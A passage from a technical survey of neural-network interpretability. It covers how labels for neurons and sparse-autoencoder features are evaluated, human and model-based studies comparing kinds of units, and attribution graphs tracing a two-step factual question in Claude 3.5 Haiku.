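A label also has to be precise enough to test. GPT-4 gave one neuron in GPT-2 XL the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that this leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30 percent of the labels in the same collection contain the vague phrase "related to".

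### Why precision and recall come apart

Suppose a text of a million tokens refers to dogs 10,000 times, and the "dogs" unit is on for 1,000 of the million tokens, 950 of which refer to dogs.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit on | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unit off | 9,050 | 989,950 | 999,000 |

Of the 1,000 inputs that activate the unit, 950 contain a dog, so its precision is 95 percent. The full set has 10,000 inputs with dogs, so its recall is 9.5 percent. Activation is strong evidence of a dog because it raises the probability from 1 percent to 95 percent, but inactivity is almost no evidence against one because it lowers the probability only to 0.91 percent.

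The fault may lie with the label. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. With the label "animal", precision is 100 percent but recall is 50 percent, because three of the six animals leave the neuron off. With the label "dog", recall is 100 percent but precision is 67 percent, because one of the three pictures that activate the neuron shows a cat. Only "pet" gets 100 percent on both. (Readers who look up this paper or the one by Huang and colleagues will find the two terms swapped, because both papers treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

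If a unit labeled "dogs" responded only to dogs at the vet, a narrower label would fix the low recall, but no label would fix it if the unit missed dogs at random.

Finding a unit for a concept also differs from finding a concept for a unit. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three units are active for every tiger, but one of them is also active for every car. Someone searching for a tiger detector could easily pick that unit because its recall is perfect, but "tiger" would be a bad label for it.

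### How researchers write and score labels

Later work followed the example of OpenAI's 2023 project, which tested labels with simulation scores. These scores compare a neuron's real activations with those that a model predicts from the label. The project labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the vast majority of the labels scored poorly.

A simulation score depends on which passages it covers. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 percent chance that any of the five random passages contains it, so the error in the label will almost never lower the score.

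Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in a broader test. They took units with suitable labels and made each label too broad by adding random inputs to double the number it covered. Correlation over evenly sampled inputs fell for 99.9 percent of the units, but correlation over a mix of top and random inputs fell for only 60 percent.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with an easier task called detection. A language model reads a label and a set of passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the tokens that activate the feature. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection and $3,600 by the cheaper of two simulation methods.

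Paulo and colleagues argue that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes passages that do not activate the feature, but this is true only within the sample. Suppose the sample contains 100 tokens for which the "dogs" unit is on and 100 random tokens for which it is off, each treated as a passage. About 95 of the active tokens and one of the inactive tokens refer to dogs, so a perfect judge would be correct on about 97 percent of them. The label would score this well even though the unit misses nine out of ten references to dogs in ordinary text.

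| Test | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random passages | Precision at strong activations |
| Detection | Precision, and recall only if the inactive passages often contain the named thing |
| Fuzzing | Whether the label identifies the right tokens |
| Writing new text to fit the label | Recall, on typical cases |
| Changing the unit and judging the output | Effect |

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature labeled "belt" that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt". The natural passages that activate it contain the word "belt", but new text written about belts does not activate it. *FADE* also reports results for the 10 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the best simulation scores. New text written to fit those neurons' labels activated them only slightly more reliably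 than average, and their strong activations were less exclusive than average to the named concept.

### An audit of high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They measured recall by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. They measured precision by collecting text that activated each neuron and asking GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the label.

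Recall averaged 64 percent and precision 50 percent. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did not have better combined precision and recall.

The audit counted any activation above zero, so precision would probably be higher for strong activations alone. That higher precision would not apply to a display that also shows weak activations.

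### Features that miss similar text

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested features without using their labels, so a bad label couldn't explain why a feature failed to activate. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages that activated a feature and wrote 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

Most features did well when this test was applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. But of 1,347 features with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

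Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini explain little of the result. Human raters compared real examples with 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the failures and 83 percent of the real examples "indistinguishable" from the feature's other examples.

About 6 percent of well-labeled features therefore miss at least half of the text they should respond to, and labels probably do worse than this for two reasons. First, Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and features that need more than a few words of context, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Second, the new passages imitate a feature's own examples, so a feature that responds only to dogs at the vet would be tested only on passages about dogs at the vet. It could have perfect sensitivity and still have very low recall under the label "dogs".

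Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Absorption, which also increases with dictionary size, would produce this pattern.

### Weak activations and new data

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest examples with labels written from examples across its whole range. They scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that did not. Labels from the strongest examples were concise and rarely fit inactive passages, but they became much less accurate as the activations got weaker. Labels from the whole range lost less accuracy, though some were too broad to be useful. Testing only on the strongest examples would have favored the labels written from them, despite their poor accuracy on weak activations.

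New data cause a different problem, because the score itself is unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from SAEs for two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the score tells you almost nothing about the feature. Detection was the most stable of their four tests:

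| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of passages from one source | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A label's score can change for a real reason when the text comes from a different source, since a feature for computer code may have a label that works well on code and badly on novels. That reason doesn't apply to two random samples from the same source. Yet the ten features with the best detection scores on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

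Average scores over all features barely changed. The low values in the table could therefore be partly because the features were similar in quality, which left few lasting differences to measure. Either way, a single score is a poor reason to trust one label over another.

### Good labels for untrained networks

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

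In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, features from the trained and random networks had similar average scores, while the control scored near chance. The random networks did worse in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random networks in a one-layer model. Fuzzing is unreliable for individual features, according to van der Ben and colleagues, but this matters less when comparing averages.

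The labels could still be correct despite this result. Features from random networks were mostly active for one token or a few, and a label such as "the word 'bank'" can describe such a feature perfectly. Even a network with random weights passes on information about which word it received. In the trained networks, features in deeper layers covered a wider variety of tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. A high score is therefore evidence that a label describes a unit's inputs, but not that training produced the unit. The frozen baselines similarly left open whether an SAE's features had been learned.

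### What turns a unit on

A page shows where a unit is active, but the thing its label names may be elsewhere, because transformers use a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens or between parts of an image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in the image network CLIP that they named "Despair". In one picture, spilled pills caused the feature to be most active on a patch of floor in the background, so a label based on that patch would have been about floors.

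Han and colleagues traced each activation back to the image patches that contributed to it. To test the result, they started with a blank image, added patches in order of estimated importance, and recorded how quickly the activation returned. It returned faster than when they added the most active patches first. Mostly blank images are unlike the network's usual inputs, so this is good but not conclusive evidence about ordinary pictures.

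In a visual inspection of the first 100 features in each layer, features caused by something outside the active patch were rare in early layers but made up about 14 percent of those in layer 22. The highlighted patch is therefore a fair guide to what activates most features. The method explains why a unit turns on, but not how the unit then affects the output.

### What a unit changes

A label can describe what activates a neuron without describing what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might lead the model to capitalize the next word or help it count sentences, and the label "periods" fits both.

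Huang and colleagues tested how neurons affect a model's answers by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words had far more, which shows that the tasks could detect an effect. But even those neurons worked only in large groups, and no single neuron changed an answer. The failure is therefore partly due to the labels and partly due to using neurons as units.

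A feature's weights show more directly what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses a feature's decoder vector to calculate how much the feature raises the score of each possible next token. Liu and Deng counted a feature as coherent if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominated the scores. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. This share depends on the thresholds they chose, and a feature that promotes the names of many cities could fail just because the names are spelled differently.

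They then set 100 coherent features per layer to zero, each on the text that activated it most. This changed the score of each feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that had failed the test. Some change was expected because the decoder vector adds directly to that token's score, but the experiment shows that later layers do not cancel this effect.

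Other features act mainly through attention. Removing the features that Liu and Deng identified as directing a token's attention changed the attention pattern, at the median, at least 43 times as much as removing comparable features. The output words listed for such a feature could look random even though the feature has a clear function.

Some features are easier to label by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes a model produce words about reputation, though the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly reflect the input or affect the output, to find the ones worth steering.

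Correlation can even be misleading about the direction of an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by their regression coefficients and then steered them. Depending on the setting, the coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs for 21 to 50 percent of the pairs tested. The steering effects were tiny, but a viewer who relied on the coefficient would often have steered the model in the wrong direction.

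### The likeliest failure for each kind of unit

For neurons, the main risk is low precision, because many respond to several unrelated things. A label that names only one of these things will be wrong whenever another activates the neuron.

Dictionary features are usually better in this respect, which makes their low recall easy to overlook. Absorption reduces recall, as does competition between features in a TopK dictionary.

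A direction fitted to labeled examples has its label from the start, so the label's precision and recall are often good on similar data once someone has set a threshold for counting the direction as active. The label is most likely to be wrong about how the direction affects the network's output, because the network may not use the information or the direction may mix in another concept, as the "red" direction did with "triangle".

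Factorized groups are the units most likely to fail on new data, because their vectors depend on the images or sentences used to compute them. Even if the designer keeps the groups fixed, they may fit a new photograph badly.

These are the likeliest failures, not the only ones. Nobody has yet put all four kinds of unit through the same set of tests.

### What to show beside a label

A display needs examples chosen in two ways. One way is to start from the unit and show random inputs from every level of its activation, including the weakest, so that the viewer can judge the label's precision. Even if the label fits all twenty of twenty sampled inputs, its precision could still be as low as 86 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

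A display meant to show a unit's recall has to start from examples of what the label names. Someone reading random tokens on which the "dogs" unit is off would find a missed dog only about once in 110 tokens. If the display instead searched the text for dogs and showed the unit's activation on each, the viewer would see that the unit is off for nine out of ten of them. Finding examples is easy for a word but hard for a concept like deception, because a person or a language model has to collect or write them and may include only typical ones.

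A label's score should come with the name of the test, the source of the text, the models that wrote and judged the label, and the range of results over several random draws. Scoring should use different passages from those used to write the label. For an image, the display can outline the region that caused the activation as well as the region where the unit is active.

A unit's effect needs its own label, shown with the results of changing the unit and of making an equally large change to a control. These results should come from more than one prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats the consistency of a feature's effects across contexts as a separate measurement. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) warns that steering one feature usually disturbs others, so a display could also list the other features that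 changed most.

A short note under the label can give all this information. For the "dogs" unit, it might read, "When this unit is on, a dog is present in 950 of 1,000 cases. When a dog is present, this unit is on in 950 of 10,000 cases. The unit's effect has not been tested."

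## Tests of which units people and models understand better

A label with known precision and recall describes what one unit does, but it doesn't show which kind of unit a display should use. Some studies have compared kinds of unit directly by having people match images or rate text examples, or by having a language model predict a classifier's answers. Most compare neurons with a single alternative, and the two studies with the widest range of units used software instead of people.

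### The image-matching task

The tests with images go back to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activate it least, with two new photographs between them. They had to pick the new photograph that strongly activates the channel, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For example, a participant who noticed that the strong examples all contain stripes could look for stripes in the new photographs.

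Borowski and colleagues tested whether the synthetic pictures made by feature visualization help people predict a channel's activation. The pictures helped, but photographs helped more, with accuracy of 82 percent for synthetic pictures and 92 percent for photographs. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any example images, accuracy was close to chance. Participants who knew such networks well did no better than lay people.

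The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants. They used photographs from the extremes of each channel's range to make the task as easy as possible, so people would probably do worse with ordinary photographs. Still, the comparison is a good reason to put real photographs beside the synthetic pictures in a semantic dictionary.

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the task on 80 units from each of nine networks. They concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to understand. Like the original experiments, theirs used only the networks' own units, so they could not show whether another kind of unit would be easier to understand.

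### Neurons and factorized groups

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues compared neurons with a representation they call "dictionary-based". They computed it with CRAFT, which uses NMF, so the study tests factorized groups, not the dictionary features of an SAE. They preferred NMF because it suits the activations of a ReLU layer and because SAEs are more sensitive to training settings.

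For each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, they:

1. chose 80 neurons from many different layers;
2. took the 300 images that activate each neuron most and factorized the layer's activations on those images into ten groups;
3. kept the group that was most often the strongest of the ten;
4. made one set of trials with example images for the neuron and another with example images for the group.

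The study recruited 481 people and collected 16,835 responses. Its analysis included 392 participants, after excluding those who failed practice trials or attention checks. Each participant did 40 trials and saw either neurons or groups, not both.

| Experiment | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with groups |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
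| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and groups did significantly better in all three experiments.

The matched categories address a flaw in the original task. In one trial, the weakly activating images made it obvious that the neuron was not a monkey detector, so a participant could answer correctly without knowing what the neuron detected. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. If the strong examples were fish with visible scales, the weak examples would also be fish. When a category had too few such images, they used a broader one. After looking through the resulting trials, they judged that the control had only partly worked.

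The gap in accuracy understates the difference in how often participants recognized the pattern, because guessing alone gives 50 percent accuracy. If a participant recognizes the pattern in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, participants in the second experiment recognized the pattern in about 52 percent of trials with neurons and 70 percent with groups. For VGG16, the figures are 54 and 63 percent. Groups have a worthwhile advantage, but people could also make sense of many neurons.

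The evidence that the advantage of groups grows with depth is weak. Accuracy with groups rose toward the later layers in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24. Only the correlations for groups were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but this does not show that they differ from the correlations for neurons. A standard test of the difference, which treats the two sets of units as independent, gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16. A growing advantage would make sense, though, if neurons in deeper layers mix more features.

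The choice of unit also changed which network looked easier to understand. With neurons, VGG16 led by less than a point, which could easily be chance. With groups, ResNet50 led by 3.6 points (p = 0.016 in a one-sided test, or about 0.03 in the more usual two-sided test). An earlier automated study of neurons had put VGG16 ahead, so this result suggests that ranking networks by their neurons alone can mislead.

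Colin and colleagues attribute the change to greater superposition in ResNet50. They scored how concentrated each group's weights are, from 0 for equal weights on every neuron in the layer to 1 for all the weight on one neuron. In a layer of four neurons, equal weights on two of them would score 0.59. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's groups were spread over more neurons. This is evidence that its neurons are more mixed, but a network that had only rotated its features, without any superposition, would also have low scores.

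A more serious weakness is that the groups, unlike the neurons, were fitted to images. The factorization finds neurons that are active together on a specific 300 images, so the images that activate a group most may resemble each other even if the network never uses that combination of neurons. A fair control would be a group fitted in the same way to a network with random weights. The experiment also didn't test groups fitted to a layer's activations on all kinds of images, which is how a designer would probably compute them for a general display.

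### Guessing by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and colleagues, May 2026) measured how well participants can do by elimination alone. In trials from the experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images that ranked near the middle for each unit, around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These images carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent.

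Accuracy fell to 60.0 percent for ResNet50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants, 1,840 trials). Both are significantly above chance. In the original experiment, accuracy was 83 percent for ResNet50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each network's baseline leaves a gain of 23 points for ResNet50 and 26 or 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

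Elimination could affect a comparison of units in the same way if it helps more with groups than with neurons. Nobody has run this control on factorized groups. Elimination is unlikely to account for the whole 8.9-point gap in ResNet50, because that gap appeared in the experiment with matched categories, which make elimination harder. But 50 percent is probably too low a baseline for either kind of unit, in which case the formula above overstates how often participants recognized a pattern.

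### Confidence and accuracy

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong alternative. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

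All the units were SAE features from six vision transformers, so the experiment shows how much results can vary between networks when the kind of unit stays the same. The median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose vision model, to 86 for a model of similar size trained only to classify labeled images. A random click scores about 50 and a perfect one 100. A comparison of units in one or two networks may therefore not hold in others. Networks whose features were active in small, concentrated regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but six networks are too few to establish a cause.

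Participants were most confident about DINOv2 (3.68 on average), even though its features had the lowest clicking score and people's descriptions of the same feature agreed least. Confidence correlated only weakly with how well a description fit the feature's images (0.34) and with how well people's descriptions agreed (0.30). The scores for fit came from CLIP, which was one of the six networks under test, but six alternatives gave similar results.

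Viewers' confidence is only weakly linked to their accuracy, so a display can leave them sure of a wrong interpretation. For the same reason, when studies ask people to rate how interpretable a unit seems, the ratings may not show how well people understand it. Researchers have tested most units in language models this way.

### Ratings of units in language models

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a one-layer language model. According to Colin and colleagues, one member of Bricken's team rated 162 units, using examples from across each unit's range of activation, and found the features substantially more interpretable than the neurons. Sampling the whole range is a strength, but the ratings reflect the judgment of one person, who had helped develop the method.

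Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, collected ratings from more people. For each unit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, raters saw a page showing the tokens and passages that activated the unit and the output words most affected by switching it off. They wrote a description of the unit and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | SAE features |
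|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effects on whether a verb is singular or plural | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effects on a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features scored higher in every row, and features that mattered to a task scored higher than random features. Choosing neurons by their effects made little difference to their scores.

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of a training program for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They don't report how many people took part, and they acknowledge that a random sample of people would probably vary more. They noticed that raters tended to describe topics, such as politics, and overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

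Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of MLP and attention blocks. The low scores for neurons are therefore good evidence against displaying these coordinates, but much weaker evidence against displaying the hidden activations of an MLP block.

Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem in Claude 3 Sonnet by comparing SAE features with MLP neurons. They first checked that the features were not copies of neurons, and found that for 82 percent of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They then inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable than the features, and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

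In a larger test, Claude 3 Opus labeled 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the labels were scored by simulation. The features scored significantly higher. In another test, Claude 3 Opus graded how well the text that activated a unit fit the unit's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Features again scored higher.

The grading test measures precision. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring recall, so the comparison does not test for low recall, which is the most likely fault of SAE features.

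All three studies favor SAE features, even though they used different models and judges. We can therefore be fairly confident that people will usually find a random SAE feature easier to describe than a random neuron. None of the studies tested factorized groups, so they do not show whether SAE features are easier to understand than groups.

### Image similarity as a substitute for people

Including more kinds of unit makes tests with people expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel cost about $12,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the participants with a score, using a second image network to measure the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most.

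One study compared neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small images with directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis (ICA), NMF, k-means clustering and SAEs. ICA looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent of each other. The k-means directions had the highest average score, −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

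This ranking is weak evidence because K-means groups images with similar activations, and the score rewards top images with similar activations in another network, so the method optimizes nearly the same property that the score measures. The score also matched people's choices only moderately well, and only in early layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore restricted most of their analysis to an early layer, but the limited evidence from people suggests that neurons fall further behind in later layers.

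Other automatic scores have similar problems. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the simulation score from language models to image networks and checked it in a user study. The standard measures for SAEs in image networks did not correlate with this score or with each other. A kind of unit that ranks first on one automatic measure may therefore rank last on another, and neither ranking would show what people understand.

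### Predicting a classifier's answers

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what a network will do. The networks were text classifiers. One sorted short biographies by profession, for example, and another sorted tweets by emotion. A language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, took the place of a human user:

1. It read a description of the task and a list of the units that matter most for each class. Each unit appeared as a few words, such as the five words that activate it most.
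2. In most versions, it saw some texts with the classifier's answers.
3. It predicted the classifier's answers on new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's answers, including its mistakes.

Scores from different datasets and classifiers are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each combination of settings as a vote. They counted how often one kind of unit did better than another, then ranked each kind by how many others it beat or tied. The table gives the ranks for the last layer before the output. "Raw coordinates" are the layer's values without decomposition, and SVD is singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA). Different kinds of unit can share a rank, and some ranks may be skipped.

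| Classifier | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw coordinates | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, positive | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5, positive | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

PCA and SVD did worse overall than no explanation, although they reconstruct activations more accurately than any other method with the same number of units. Poché and colleagues suggest that these methods pack information about every text into as few dimensions as possible, while NMF and SAEs use only a few units for each text. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor sign that an explanation will be useful.

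NMF ranked first, but Poché and colleagues could test it on only two classifiers, DistilBERT and T5, which they had to retrain to produce the non-negative activations NMF needs. Raw coordinates also ranked high in these two, coming first in one and second in the other. In the three classifiers that were not retrained, raw coordinates came third or fourth, and in two of those they did worse than no explanation. A likely reason for the difference is that requiring non-negative activations makes the axes special, since rotating the activations would make some of them negative. The result therefore gives little reason to replace the layer's own coordinates with groups in the two retrained classifiers.

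Poché and colleagues used an older SAE design and acknowledge that their results likely underestimate how well current SAEs would do. For a classifier whose activations can be negative, they recommend SAEs, or ICA as the simpler choice.

When the language model was given the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, probably because it could match a biography mentioning operations to "surgeon" without them. Explanations clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced the names with codes such as "Class_0". The units ranked similarly with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the order doesn't depend on one model. But all three are language models, and nobody has shown that the order would be the same for people.

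### Understanding a unit and understanding the network

The image-matching task and most ratings depend only on what activates a unit, so they measure whether the unit's examples are coherent but not whether the network uses the unit.

Colin and colleagues checked that their units mattered by estimating how sensitive the network's answer was to a change in each unit's strength. Groups and neurons did not differ significantly in ResNet50, and groups were slightly more important in VGG16. This makes it unlikely that the groups were easier to understand only because they were irrelevant. However, changing a group changes several neurons at once, which would affect the answer even if the network never used those neurons as a unit.

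The study of six vision transformers gives a more direct sign that a feature can be easy to understand without being faithful to the network. People understood features that depended on the SAE's random seed about as well as features that did not. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each network with a different seed, and counted a feature as stable if the second SAE had one with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only half of the CLIP features were stable, but leaving out the unstable ones lowered CLIP's median clicking score only from 0.797 to 0.764. In the other networks the score changed by even less, and sometimes rose.

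Asking users to predict a classifier's answers tests an explanation against the network's behavior, but a wrong explanation can still lead to right predictions. Suppose a classifier recognizes surgeons by the word "hospital", but an explanation attributes this to the word "scalpel". If the two words usually occur in the same biographies, a user who believes the explanation will predict most answers correctly. The error would show only on a biography with just one of the words, or if someone changed the unit and looked at the result.

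Marks and colleagues ran a test similar to this last one. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked at the SAE features that most affected the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as one that activated on female-related words in biographies of women. On balanced biographies, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, where 50 percent would mean no relationship.

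They found the neurons too hard to interpret for a person to make the same judgment. Instead, they removed the neurons with the largest gender-related effects, as measured on balanced biographies, information that the person inspecting the features did not have. Accuracy reached only 75.5 percent, and 73.2 percent of the answers still matched gender. This was one experiment on a small model, and its neurons include the same arbitrary coordinates as the ratings. But it tested whether a person's reading of the features was accurate enough to change the network in the intended way, which coherent examples and correct predictions cannot establish.

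## The same computation shown in neurons and in learned features

Interpreting every unit correctly doesn't explain how the units combine to produce an answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of how units influence one another and the output on one input. Researchers have made such graphs with learned features and with neurons for the same two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

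### How an attribution graph works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, whereas a feature of an ordinary transcoder adds to the output of only one layer. For each prompt, they built a copy of the model in which these features replace the MLP blocks. They then added back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, so that the copy's output exactly matches the model's on that prompt.

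The graph has four kinds of node: active features, tokens in the prompt, candidates for the next token, and reconstruction errors. Each edge is the activation of one node times a fixed weight connecting it to another. A feature's incoming edges add up to its score before the sparsity rule is applied. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a score of 5, with 3 coming from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error node. A viewer can trace the first two back toward the prompt, but not the error node, which has no label and no incoming edges. For one prompt, a request for malware in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.

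The edges add up this neatly only because Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention fixed at its values for the prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. When they asked a model to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option.

### Pruning and grouping

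Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues convert each node's incoming edges into shares of its total input. They then multiply the shares along each path. In the example, "Texas" provides 60 percent of the input to "say Austin". If a "Dallas" feature provides half of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" along that path is 30 percent. The researchers add up each node's influence over every path to the output and keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total.

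Pruning the graph by influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while keeping 95 percent of the influence left 236 and keeping 70 percent left 27. The size of the graph is therefore partly the designer's choice, so a display should report how much influence it omits.

Viewers usually read an even simpler diagram, in which a person has merged similar nodes into "supernodes". For a prompt containing the name "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because the model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered. They also tried to group nodes automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates the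 graphs, with a viewer on Neuronpedia, but interpreting them remains slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of annotating activations by hand for the Dallas graph alone.

A graph describes the copy and may not match the original model, so it needs to be tested. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. In a broader test, the copy and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over several layers, so long chains of influence are less reliable than short ones.

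### From Dallas to Austin in learned features

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced the answer through a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, labeled the features from the examples that activated them, and grouped them by hand.

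In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". The model thus computes the state as an intermediate step, although Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a shortcut at the same time.

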